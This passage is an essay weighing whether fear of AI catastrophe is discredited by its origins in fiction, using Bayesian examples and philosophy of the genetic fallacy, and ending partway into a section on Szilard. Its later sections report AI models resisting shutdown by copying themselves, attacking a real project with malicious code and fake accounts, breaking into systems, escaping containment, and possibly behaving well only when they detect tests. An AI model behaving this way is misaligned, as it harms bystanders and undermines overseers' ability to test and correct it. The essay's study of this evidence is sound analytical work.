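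The suspicion that a belief in AI risk came from fiction is harder to dismiss among people who know the arguments, because a person can be convinced by a film and learn the arguments afterward. Asking for her reasons will not reveal this, since she will sincerely give the arguments. Seeing how she responds when one of them fails would be more informative. Suppose she says that she fears a sudden takeover because of Good's intelligence explosion, and then becomes convinced that each improvement in a machine makes the next one harder to find. If she is no less afraid than before, and has no other argument for a sudden takeover, then her belief did not depend on Good's reasoning.

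## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Suppose a film did give this woman her fear, and she learned the arguments afterward. Logic textbooks usually teach that the fear's origin has no bearing on whether the danger is real. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, illustrates the textbook view with the belief that a cat is on a mat. If the cat is there, the belief is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it comes from good eyesight or a blow to the head.

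The textbooks rely on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made famous in 1938, between how someone came to think of an idea (discovery) and what supports it (justification). On a standard definition cited in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (Ward 2010), the genetic fallacy is treating facts about discovery as facts about justification. But the two can overlap, as when a clunking noise both causes and justifies a driver's belief that her car needs servicing. Ward defends the study of origins as a useful part of inquiry even where it is fallacious. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, reads Ward as giving it a modest role, in which it can call a justification into question without conclusively undermining it.

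In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that a claim's origin matters a great deal when we have no strong independent evidence about it. His first example fits the textbook view that judging a claim by its origin is a fallacy. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and tobacco companies later used this to argue against bans elsewhere. Boudry thinks this argument was bad only because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. But if a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you will stop taking the claim seriously.

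A reader objected that Boudry confuses whether a belief is true with whether it is reasonable to hold. The objection is only partly right, because although the friend's diagnosis doesn't change the facts about his phone, it does affect how reliable his word is as evidence of them, and often his word was the only evidence.

### Reliable, random and anti-reliable causes

According to Klement, it is much easier to support a belief by its origin than to refute it that way. If someone with good eyesight forms a belief about a cat by seeing it from six feet away in daylight, her belief is probably true. If she consults a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, her belief is as likely to be right as wrong. A belief's origin shows that it is probably false only if the belief came from an anti-reliable process, one that produces false beliefs more often than true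 ones. Klement's examples are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and people who trust an astrologer's very detailed predictions. He thinks such processes are rare and considers even wishful thinking unreliable rather than anti-reliable.

The origin of a belief counts against it only if the process that produced it is anti-reliable, meaning that it is more likely to produce the belief if the belief is false than if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then below 1. It is above 1 for a reliable process and equal to 1 for a random one.

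Velasco's lecture *Evolution and Ethics* outlines a 1994 paper by the philosopher Elliott Sober, which discusses random processes and whether evolution undermines ethics. The origin of a belief does not by itself show that the belief is false. An argument from origin to falsehood becomes respectable with the added premise that whatever formed the belief was independent of the truth.

This seems to conflict with Klement, who holds that a random origin doesn't make a belief likely to be false, but both can be right. Suppose a man picks a four-digit number out of a hat and believes that it opens a combination lock. He is almost certainly wrong, but the number had a one in 10,000 chance of being right before he drew it, and drawing it didn't change that. Detailed astrology fails for the same reason. Someone who believes every detail of *The Terminator* because she saw the film is like the man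 with the lock. If she took only the AI risk claim from it, that claim is as probable as it was without the film.

A critic might hope to find an anti-reliable process in human psychology. Boudry describes research suggesting that our brains evolved to err toward seeing agents, because mistaking the wind for a predator was less dangerous than missing a real one. He uses this to explain belief in gods, and a critic could use it to explain belief in scheming machines. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) similarly traces the fear of such machines to "equal parts anthropomorphism and narrative necessity".

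But when an oversensitive alarm goes off, that is still weak evidence for an agent, not evidence against one. Suppose the alarm goes off 99% of the time when an agent is present and 60% of the time when none is. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, which raises a 10% credence that an agent is present to 15.5%.

### What an informed person's belief is worth

People often do not know what caused a belief, so they argue from the best explanation of it. Klement was sure that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens, although he could not remember how he knew. He did not form such beliefs at random, so he concluded that he had probably got this one from a newspaper or another reliable source, and that it was probably true.

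Many people reason about AI in the same way. They argue that the people who build it are afraid of it, and that the best explanation is that these builders have seen something frightening, so the danger is probably real. A critic can reply that something else explains the builders' fear better. Klement shows that this reply, though it looks like the genetic fallacy, is legitimate because the argument it answers was already about where a belief came from. If the critic's explanation is better, the argument fails, though the danger may still be real.

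The running example, with invented figures, shows how much the critic can achieve. Suppose someone gives the AI risk claim a credence of 10%. She picks an informed person without knowing his opinion, then learns that he believes the claim. If the chance that such a person believes it is 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a credence of 30.8%.

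Now she learns that stories alone can produce the belief. If the claim is true, most informed people already believe it because of the evidence, so stories can add only a few believers, and the chance of belief rises from 0.80 to 0.85. If the claim is false, many more people could still come to believe it through stories, and the chance rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The ratio of the two chances is now 0.85/0.50, or 1.7, and her credence should be 15.9%.

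| What can produce the belief | Chance of belief if the claim is true | Chance of belief if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 30.8% |
| Evidence or stories | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 15.9% |
| Stories, whatever the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 10% |
| Something that favors false beliefs | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 8.5% |

Her credence falls from 30.8% to 15.9% through explaining away. The origin of the belief does count against it in one sense, since she has lost about three quarters of what the informed person's opinion had added. If stories would have convinced him whatever the evidence was, she loses the rest and returns to 10%. Learning the origin can take her below 10% only if the process that produced his belief is anti-reliable, as in the last row.

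Her estimate could also fall below 10% if she learned that the informed person had studied the evidence and rejected the claim. Using the first row's figures, the chance that he would reject it is 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so her estimate would fall to 2.7%. But it would fall because the evidence had failed to convince him, and it would fall just as far if nobody had ever made a film about robots.

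It is also a mistake to count each believer as separate evidence when their beliefs share an origin. If three informed people had each reached the belief independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, her credence would rise to 35.3%. If all three got the belief from the same novels, the second and third add very little to the evidence from the first.

### The case against the believers

In October 2026, Ball questioned the authority of the people giving the warnings. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, saying the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another researcher there, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said on the British television program *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

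Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where these claims came from and assumed that people who make a technology must know best. In his account, the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines. It has also cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond the rest of us, and now seems to believe it.

Ball is right that building a technology does not make someone an expert on what it will do to civilization. But much of his argument is about the audience. Stories may help explain why the presenter could only answer Hinton with "Wow. Oh my god," but they don't explain why Hinton holds his views. Ball also writes that the real counterargument to the warnings concerns their framing, not numbers or probabilities. But a viewer who ignores the insiders still has to decide how likely the danger is, whatever the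 framing.

Grba argues that the novels that inspire engineers also "sweeten" certain concepts, so that even these experts accept them regardless of their validity and neglect the alternatives. Grba adds that fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but not valid foresight, because writers tailor it to a popular audience. Such influence on experts is at least possible. Sober remarks in *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory* that rituals can persist although no god answers the prayers, and that some scientific ideas may also persist for reasons other than the evidence. He advises against accepting that suggestion glibly or dismissing it out of hand.

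West Coast Stat Views makes the boldest historical claim, that AI optimists and doomsayers alike get their ideas mainly from postwar science fiction, filtered through films, television and comics. Its example is Arthur C. Clarke's 1965 story "Dial F for Frankenstein", an early version of the idea that a complex enough system will spontaneously become superintelligent and develop vengefulness and a survival instinct. Some people may believe this, but neither Good's argument nor Bostrom's requires a machine that is vengeful or becomes superintelligent spontaneously. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the safer remark that the scenario echoes science fiction, but that resemblance doesn't show that people got the idea from fiction.

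The clearest version of the dismissal is a reader's reply beneath *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*. Its steps are roughly these:

1. There is no clear sign of an AI catastrophe in the near future, and no obvious path to one that uses only well-understood phenomena.
2. So far, things like it happen only in science fiction.
3. If the threat seems imminent to you, the likeliest explanation is that you are taking science fiction as a reliable guide.
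4. It is not a reliable guide, since stories are full of teleportation, antigravity and faster-than-light ships, none of which is close to happening.

The reader who wrote this conceded that it may not be a good argument. It is better than most because it offers another explanation for the belief and a separate reason to distrust fiction, which it names as the cause. But it depends almost entirely on its first step, the claim that there is no sign of the danger and no path to it. If that claim is true, it is enough reason to doubt the danger, and explaining why people believe in it adds nothing. If there is a sign or a path, fiction is no longer the most likely explanation for the belief. People who point to the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face reject the first step, and telling them that they have watched too many films doesn't answer them.

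The critics' explanations also compete with one another. If commercial interest is enough to explain why AI companies talk about godlike machines, there is less need to suppose that their staff learned the idea from Clarke. (Commercial interest is an awkward explanation of Coxon, who resigned and accused two employers of gambling with people's lives.)

### Possible error and probable error

So far the problem has been how much to trust other people's beliefs, but a person also has to decide how much to trust her own if she suspects that films influenced them.

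In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by definition and those that depend on facts about the world, while Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

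Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when a discovery like Cohen's should lower a person's confidence. Not every such discovery should, because irrelevant factors have influenced nearly everything anyone believes. To separate the cases, she imagines an experiment. The participants watch a short video, then read data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. One participant finds overwhelming evidence in the data that they do, and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that hidden cues in the video primed half the participants to misread the data.

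The participant can't answer that the data were convincing and so she must have been in the lucky half, because they would have seemed just as convincing in the other half. The experimenter could also have been primed at some time, but has no particular reason to think so and can carry on as before. The participant has learned that she has about a 50% chance of being wrong, whereas the experimenter knows only that error is possible.

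Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason does not rely on the belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. In the dispute over AI, this rule prevents a believer in the danger from replying that films led her to the truth by luck. It also prevents a critic from arguing that because the danger is imaginary, whatever led people to believe in it must be misleading.

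A stricter rule would require people to lower their confidence unless they had independent grounds for thinking themselves reliable. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is suspicious of this rule, which resembles the demands of skeptics about all knowledge. Vavova rejects it. Under this rule, anyone who has seen *The Terminator* would have to prove that the film had not affected them before holding any opinion about AI, including the opinion that AI is safe.

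White suspects that discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief is worrying only because it reveals disagreement. On that view, a believer should worry less about the science fiction she watched as a child than about the equally well-informed people who think she is wrong. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would still be doubtful. This matters for AI because the people who work on it may have grown up with the same books, and in that case their agreement would be little reason to think they are right.

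By Vavova's standard, Ball and Grba have shown that believers could be mistaken because of fiction, but not that they probably are. Nearly everyone has seen a film about murderous machines, including people who find the danger absurd, so we can infer little about who is mistaken from who has seen one. The evidence would be stronger if researchers gave two groups the same technical papers, showed one group a frightening film first, and found that this group rated the arguments much more highly.

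Vavova also suggests that Cohen's fellow students may have agreed with their teachers because the teachers were charismatic, an effect she thinks might be stronger in smaller, more concentrated communities. This may be a more serious worry for believers than the influence of films. If a few admired writers persuaded most of the people who fear AI, the agreement among those people is weaker evidence than it seems, even if fiction never influenced them. The same is true of a group of skeptics persuaded by a writer they admire.

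Many real cases fall between the puppy example and the mere possibility of error. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls them gray cases. In these cases, learning about the influence causes worry and gives a practical reason to investigate further, but it does not justify giving up the belief. Someone who suspects that *The Terminator* frightened her into her opinion of AI would have reason to go back over the arguments.

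### Whether researchers' reasons depend on stories

One way to test the dismissal is to remove the stories from researchers' stated reasons and see whether anything is missing. Grba, though hostile to the whole subject, describes reasoning that takes nothing from novels. By Grba's account, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) mainly extrapolates from existing programs that optimize for fixed objectives chosen by people. Grba even calls it plausible that engineers might irreversibly entrust critical tasks to powerful systems that they cannot adequately control.

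Grba complains that Bostrom's work is full of science-fictional tropes, but two of the objections to Bostrom's argument have nothing to do with fiction. One is that nobody knows whether a computer can reproduce human thought. The other is that software with a predefined goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require it to, since the machine would seek control as a means to its existing goal. But this dispute is about how machines would behave, and both sides could argue it without referring to fiction.

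The critic can answer that people found the stated reasons after they already held the belief. Boudry argues against theology this way. He says cognitive science explains both why people believe in God and why the arguments for God seem compelling, and he suspects that theologians constructed those arguments afterward to justify what they already felt. If fiction also makes arguments about AI seem compelling, Good's argument may seem stronger than it is to anyone who grew up on robot stories. This is possible, but it explains only why a bad argument might seem good. Someone still has to show that Good's argument is bad, and a reader who never cared for science fiction can check the argument.

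It would also help to know whether researchers changed their minds after technical results. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. Films alone don't explain that timing, just as they don't explain when the public became afraid, but this is weak evidence because he may have become afraid at some other time. His estimates of the danger before and after particular experiments would be much better evidence, especially if some of them went down.

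He does cite an experiment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes him telling an audience about a model that copied itself onto another server, which he took to show that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The magazine's writer checked the transcripts from the testing organization, Apollo Research, and found that a human had instructed the model to promote renewable energy and to achieve that goal at all costs, because nothing else mattered. On this reading, the model tried to avoid being shut down only because of that instruction.

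Klement gives an example of how one more fact can undermine a reasonable inference. An onlooker sees a man in a business suit walk into a convenience store and expects him to buy something, but then notices his ski mask and pistol. The transcripts similarly undermine Hinton's conclusion that the model has desires of its own. They do less to undermine the claim that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the instructions that Quanta Magazine quotes gave the model a goal and did not tell it to copy itself.

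The test's designers may have had a film plot in mind, and the magazine's writer compares the test to an improvised scene. But Hinton gave a reason that a critic could examine by reading the transcripts, and the criticism would be just as good if Hinton had never seen a film.

### Disbelief has causes too

Films may also have persuaded people that there is no danger. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) blames Hollywood for turning the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will escape human control, into a story about armies of hostile robots. Serious writers on the subject worried about machines that are indifferent to people, and articles correcting the confusion did not end it. Someone who knows only the films may think she has already heard the claim and that it is silly. She may also have watched the heroes win so often that the danger seems unreal.

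A skeptic's disbelief can be debunked in the same way. In the running example, an informed skeptic's disbelief lowered the credence from 10% to 2.7%. Suppose that films have made the subject seem ridiculous in his circle, so that the chance that he disbelieves the claim is 0.50 if it is true and 0.85 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.59 instead of 0.25, and the credence falls only to 6.1%. His opinion still counts against the claim, but less than before. Discounting it can bring the credence back toward 10% but not above it.

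Skeptics have stated reasons as well. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the investor Marc Andreessen's case against AI risk into numbered premises. He holds that the claim that AI is dangerous is unfalsifiable, and that it contradicts itself by imagining machines able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule would derail them. A believer who dismissed this case on the suspicion that Andreessen is picturing a film computer, the kind a clever hero can defeat, would make the same mistake as someone who tells Hinton that he has seen too many films. The charge of contradiction deserves a direct answer, such as the earlier point that a machine can understand people's wishes without pursuing them.

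Anyone who discounts beliefs for their origin therefore has to do it for both believers and skeptics. Suppose the person in the running example hears from one informed believer and one informed skeptic. If she takes both at full strength, the ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel and she stays at 10%. If she discounts both because films have influenced their circles, the ratios become 1.7 and 0.59, which also cancel. If she discounts only the believer, her credence drops to 4.5%, although she has learned nothing about AI.

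## What remains once the arguments have been examined

The person in the running example has been learning about the danger from what other people believe. She could instead read the arguments herself. If she finds them good, a film with the same conclusion should usually not change her confidence any further, because the arguments screen off the film from the claim.

### Two sick actors

Reichenbach also gave screening off its standard definition, in his posthumous book *The Direction of Time* (1956). According to his common-cause principle, if two events happen together more often than chance would explain and neither causes the other, then an earlier event causes both, and the correlation disappears once we know whether that event happened.

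The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) puts numbers on one of Reichenbach's examples. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theater company usually eat at the same restaurants, and on 10% of nights the food is tainted. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is tainted and a 10% chance if it is not, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. A manager who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise the probability that the leading lady is ill from 17% to 43%. But if the manager already knows that the food was tainted, that probability is 80%, and hearing about the leading man does not change it.

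With AI, the research of the day is the food, and the story and the later technology are the two actors. The arguments screen off the story if

P(claim | arguments, story) = P(claim | arguments),

where the vertical bar means "given". The condition holds when, among claims with equally good arguments, writers depict the true ones no more often than the false ones.

### Arguments and authority

Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) applies the same idea to experts. Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist, and another from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Knowing nothing else, he gives the first a probability of 90% and the second 10%. Then both speakers present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur checks the references. If he can follow the cases, the geologist's authority now gives the first statement at best a minor advantage.

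This happens because true statements tend to have good arguments, and experts tend to believe what has good arguments. The geologist's belief was a sign of arguments that Arthur had not seen, and it adds little once he has seen them. But someone who knows only what an expert believes can still learn a lot from hearing her reasons. A film is a weaker sign than an expert's belief, since experts at least try to believe what is true, so *The Terminator* adds even less than the geologist's reputation to a case that Arthur has checked.

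Suppose the person in the running example, whose credence is 10%, reads the main argument for the AI risk claim and judges it sound. The probability that she would judge it sound is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9 and her credence rises to 25%.

Then a friend tells her there is a film about it. Before she read anything, learning of a film would have multiplied her odds by about 1.06. Applying that ratio now would raise her credence from 25% to 26.1%, but it would count the research twice, once through the argument and once through the film, whose writers had read about it. She should stay at 25%. If she had judged the argument unsound, her credence would have fallen to 5.3%, and the film could not have raised it.

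For the same reason, she should not go below 25% because the claim sounds like a film.

### A cheap first cue

Nobody can examine the arguments for every claim, so people need a way to decide which claims deserve the effort. A forum discussion of comets and AI shows how a resemblance to science fiction might help. One participant pointed out that comets exist, can hit planets, and leave trails of debris that we see as meteor showers, whereas dangerous AI was still science fiction. Another asked what science fiction had to do with it, but granted that for judging ideas at a very abstract level, the best quick test might be whether anything similar has happened before, or whether the idea appears in fiction. After that, people should look more closely instead of applying the same test again.

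The participant compared this to guessing what laptop someone owns. A person with an iPhone is more likely to have a MacBook. But anyone who wants to know should look at the laptop, and after that has no reason to check whether the phone is an iPhone.

This is a sensible position. The first participant was right that a danger with a physical record deserves a higher starting credence than one without, but a low starting figure such as 10% can already account for the missing record. How a claim sounds may also affect what a busy person reads about first, but its influence should shrink as she learns more and disappear once she has covered everything the science fiction writers could have known. Physicists at Los Alamos dealt with an even stranger fear this way, by calculating whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere.

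### Evidence that readers cannot see

The 25% figure assumes she can follow the argument and knows about the important objections to it. Yudkowsky admits that everyone relies on authority to some extent. Experts are more likely to know about evidence on the other side, and some steps of an argument may depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He thinks people should trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than him when both say the same thing about probability, though he found a minor mistake in one of Jaynes's books.

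With AI, outsiders often cannot see the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says the science of how people might lose control of AI is in its early stages. It has no settled methods for measuring the danger, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the companies' own tests.

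A reader in this position still has to give weight to what METR's staff think. But even if she cannot judge the research at all, the ratio for a film returns only to its original value of 1.06.

A story deserves more weight if its writer knew something that the arguments leave out. Suppose the two actors also share a damp dressing room. They will then tend to fall ill together even after the manager has allowed for the food, because the damp is a second common cause. Similarly, a novelist who once worked in a weapons laboratory may have watched managers ignore warnings. If managers at AI companies behave the same way, that part of her novel will still be evidence after a reader has examined the technical arguments about machines.

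### Being convinced by an unsound argument

In logic, an argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion. The 0.2 in the example is therefore only the chance that the reader makes a mistake. She observes only that the argument convinces her, and a film can make that more likely without making the argument better.

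Suppose she grew up watching robot films, and they raise the chance that she finds an argument for a false claim convincing from 0.2 to 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and finding the argument convincing raises her probability that the claim is true to only 14.3%.

Films could also affect her judgment in other ways. They might convince a quarter of the readers who would otherwise have resisted the claim, whether or not it is true. Or they might make the subject seem ridiculous and halve her chance of taking any argument about it seriously.

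| Effect of films | Chance she is convinced if the claim is true | Chance she is convinced if it is false | Credence if convinced | Credence if not convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% | 5.3% |
| Make a false claim's argument more convincing | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Win over a quarter of those who would resist | 0.7 | 0.4 | 16.3% | 5.3% |
| Make the subject seem ridiculous | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% | 8.0% |

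In the last row, a reader who is convinced despite the ridicule should raise her probability that the claim is true to 25%. If she is not convinced, she should lower it only to 8.0%, because she might have rejected a good argument. Being convinced counts in favor of the claim in every row, because none of these effects makes her judgment worse than chance.

People who study the same arguments reach different conclusions. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions whose answers would most change their minds, but *Why They Disagree* reports that months of this work produced little convergence. At least one group was probably misjudging something,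 but the estimates don't show that films were the reason.

### Steps and questions borrowed from stories

A film is most likely to mislead a careful reader through an unstated premise. *Why They Disagree* used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a technology podcast. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. About a third of the causal claims were unstated, compared with about a tenth of the claims about present facts. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47). These figures are rough because the models had to guess at the unstated premises by assuming that the speakers were coherent.

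If someone goes from "the machine is very intelligent" to "the machine will fight to stay switched on" without explaining why, a listener who remembers HAL may fill the gap without noticing. Instrumental convergence is a real argument for that step, but the listener has not examined it. A listener who remembers the heroes' victory may just as easily assume that people will switch the machine off in time.

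One such step can do a lot of damage. Suppose an argument has five premises, each 90% likely given the ones before. The chance that all five are true is 59%. If one of them came from a film and deserves only 50%, the chance falls to 33%. (The conclusion could still be true for other reasons.)

An argument can also have gaps that its readers notice only years later. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* makes this criticism of early arguments for a fast takeoff, a very rapid jump from modest AI to superintelligence. Their supporters had not yet dealt with many possible objections, and several people became more sympathetic to a slow takeoff after others published the case for one. A reader in the early 2000s could therefore have found the arguments for a fast takeoff convincing and still had good reason not to be very confident. This does not show that the gaps came from fiction,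 or that a fast takeoff will not happen.

Stories may also influence which arguments exist. Suppose a novel inspires five people to look for independent arguments for the claim, and our reader hears about only one that would convince her. If the claim is true, the chance that at least one of the five would convince her is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If it is false, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The ratio is only about 1.5, so her credence rises to 14.1% instead of 25%. If she examined all five and only one convinced her, it would fall to 2%, so she should ask what other arguments people have tried.

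Possibilities that make poor films may get less attention than they deserve. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asks whether most of the danger comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals or from AIs that only very rarely do. An AI that nearly always does what people intend would make a poor film villain, but RohanS thinks such AIs could still carry a risk above 10% because of what they do the rest of the time. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he thought most of the risk lay with the consistently misaligned kind. Good arguments about Skynet-like machines would not settle that disagreement.

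### Restating the argument without the imagery

A reader who suspects that films have affected her judgment can try to correct for this, most simply by restating the argument in dull language. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, complains that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures the important issues. Put without that word, AI agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them and did things nobody had authorized, including breaking into websites. The events are still alarming when described this way, so the word was not what made them alarming.

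A reader can also test the argument that machines would resist being switched off by applying its reasoning outside science fiction. A government department with almost any mission has a reason to resist abolition, since it could not carry out the mission afterward. The argument can therefore seem reasonable without HAL. This check is only partial, because the department's staff also want to keep their jobs, and a machine may have no such motive.

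It also helps to write down every premise, including the unstated ones, and ask what evidence other than stories supports each one. If she is still convinced once her error rate is back to 0.2, she can return to 25%. Researchers could measure the error rate directly by giving readers an argument that has a deliberate gap, with and without film imagery, and counting how many notice the gap.

### The premises of the AI risk claim

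Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning behind the claim roughly like this:

1. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI to do.
2. Whatever its final goal, an AI is likely to adopt intermediate goals such as preserving itself and acquiring resources.
3. AI may quickly become far more intelligent than people by improving itself.
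4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it is likely to resist.
5. If it is by then far more intelligent than they are, they will be unable to regain control.

They illustrate the first premise with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could no longer eat. The premise doesn't depend on this story, and Wiener's bottle factory supports it just as well.

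*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that AI will not stop at human ability. Its evidence includes Go, where AI went in one year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. This evidence comes from real programs, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike running a company or a laboratory.

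Experts who disagree about the danger of AI mostly accept the same facts about current systems. In *Why They Disagree*, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. New findings can be relevant to both questions.

### What the findings of 2026 add

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the model's hacking skills. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

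In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the situation in a simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked just as often when left to carry on with its task. Six of the seven models tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, frequently attacked even though they answered correctly when asked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question, since a simpler one about whether the maintainer was real revealed a clear gap between answers and behaviour in only three models.

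This supports the first premise, understood broadly as the claim that developers cannot reliably make a model act as they intend. It also weakens the hopeful inference that a machine clever enough to take over would understand its instructions and therefore follow them. It provides much less evidence about the second and fourth premises, because the model was trying to finish its assigned task and nobody was trying to switch it off.

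Other findings count against a general tendency to attack. UK AISI advises caution because the design of its test contributed to the incident, and it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's own tests, training and other work. The search found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems, and no others as serious. In all four, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but had left it connected by mistake. The search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it could have missed misbehavior inside a closed system.

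The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticized Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later backed away from the letter. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, and what the testers had told them explains much of their behavior, but neither explains why Mythos 5 kept attacking someone it could identify as real in the later simulations.

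Newer models did better in Järviniemi and colleagues' study, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked. This would count against the first premise if better training were the reason. But Opus 5.5 also reasoned more often that it might be in a test, which the researchers think partly explains the improvement. A model that behaves well because it recognizes tests would produce the same result, so the improvement is weak evidence until someone separates the two explanations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

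In that report Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it redacted nothing.

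The review is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but is little evidence about the AI risk claim, which concerns more advanced AI. A model too weak to take over is safe in that respect whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio for this finding is close to 1. If METR had found that the risk was low because alignment training worked reliably, that would have counted against the claim. Evan Hubinger drew the same distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). Hubinger thought most current language models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

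The third premise, that AI may speed up its own improvement, received some support in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold is far short of an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

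Fiction could still matter to findings like these in another way, if the models learned some of their behavior from stories.

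## When stories help to bring about what they depict

People sometimes act on a story in ways that can make its events more or less likely. AI models may do something similar, because developers train them on text that includes a lot of fiction. The human cases are older and easier to judge.

### Szilard and *The World Set Free*

In Berlin in 1932, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells had written in 1913. In the novel, people release the energy of the atom for industry, and then atomic bombs destroy the major cities in a world war. A year later, as a refugee in London, Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had called talk of industrial-scale atomic power "moonshine". This set him thinking, and as he crossed a street he saw how it might work. If an atom that absorbed one neutron gave off two,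 those two could act on two more atoms, and a large enough lump of the material would sustain a chain reaction.

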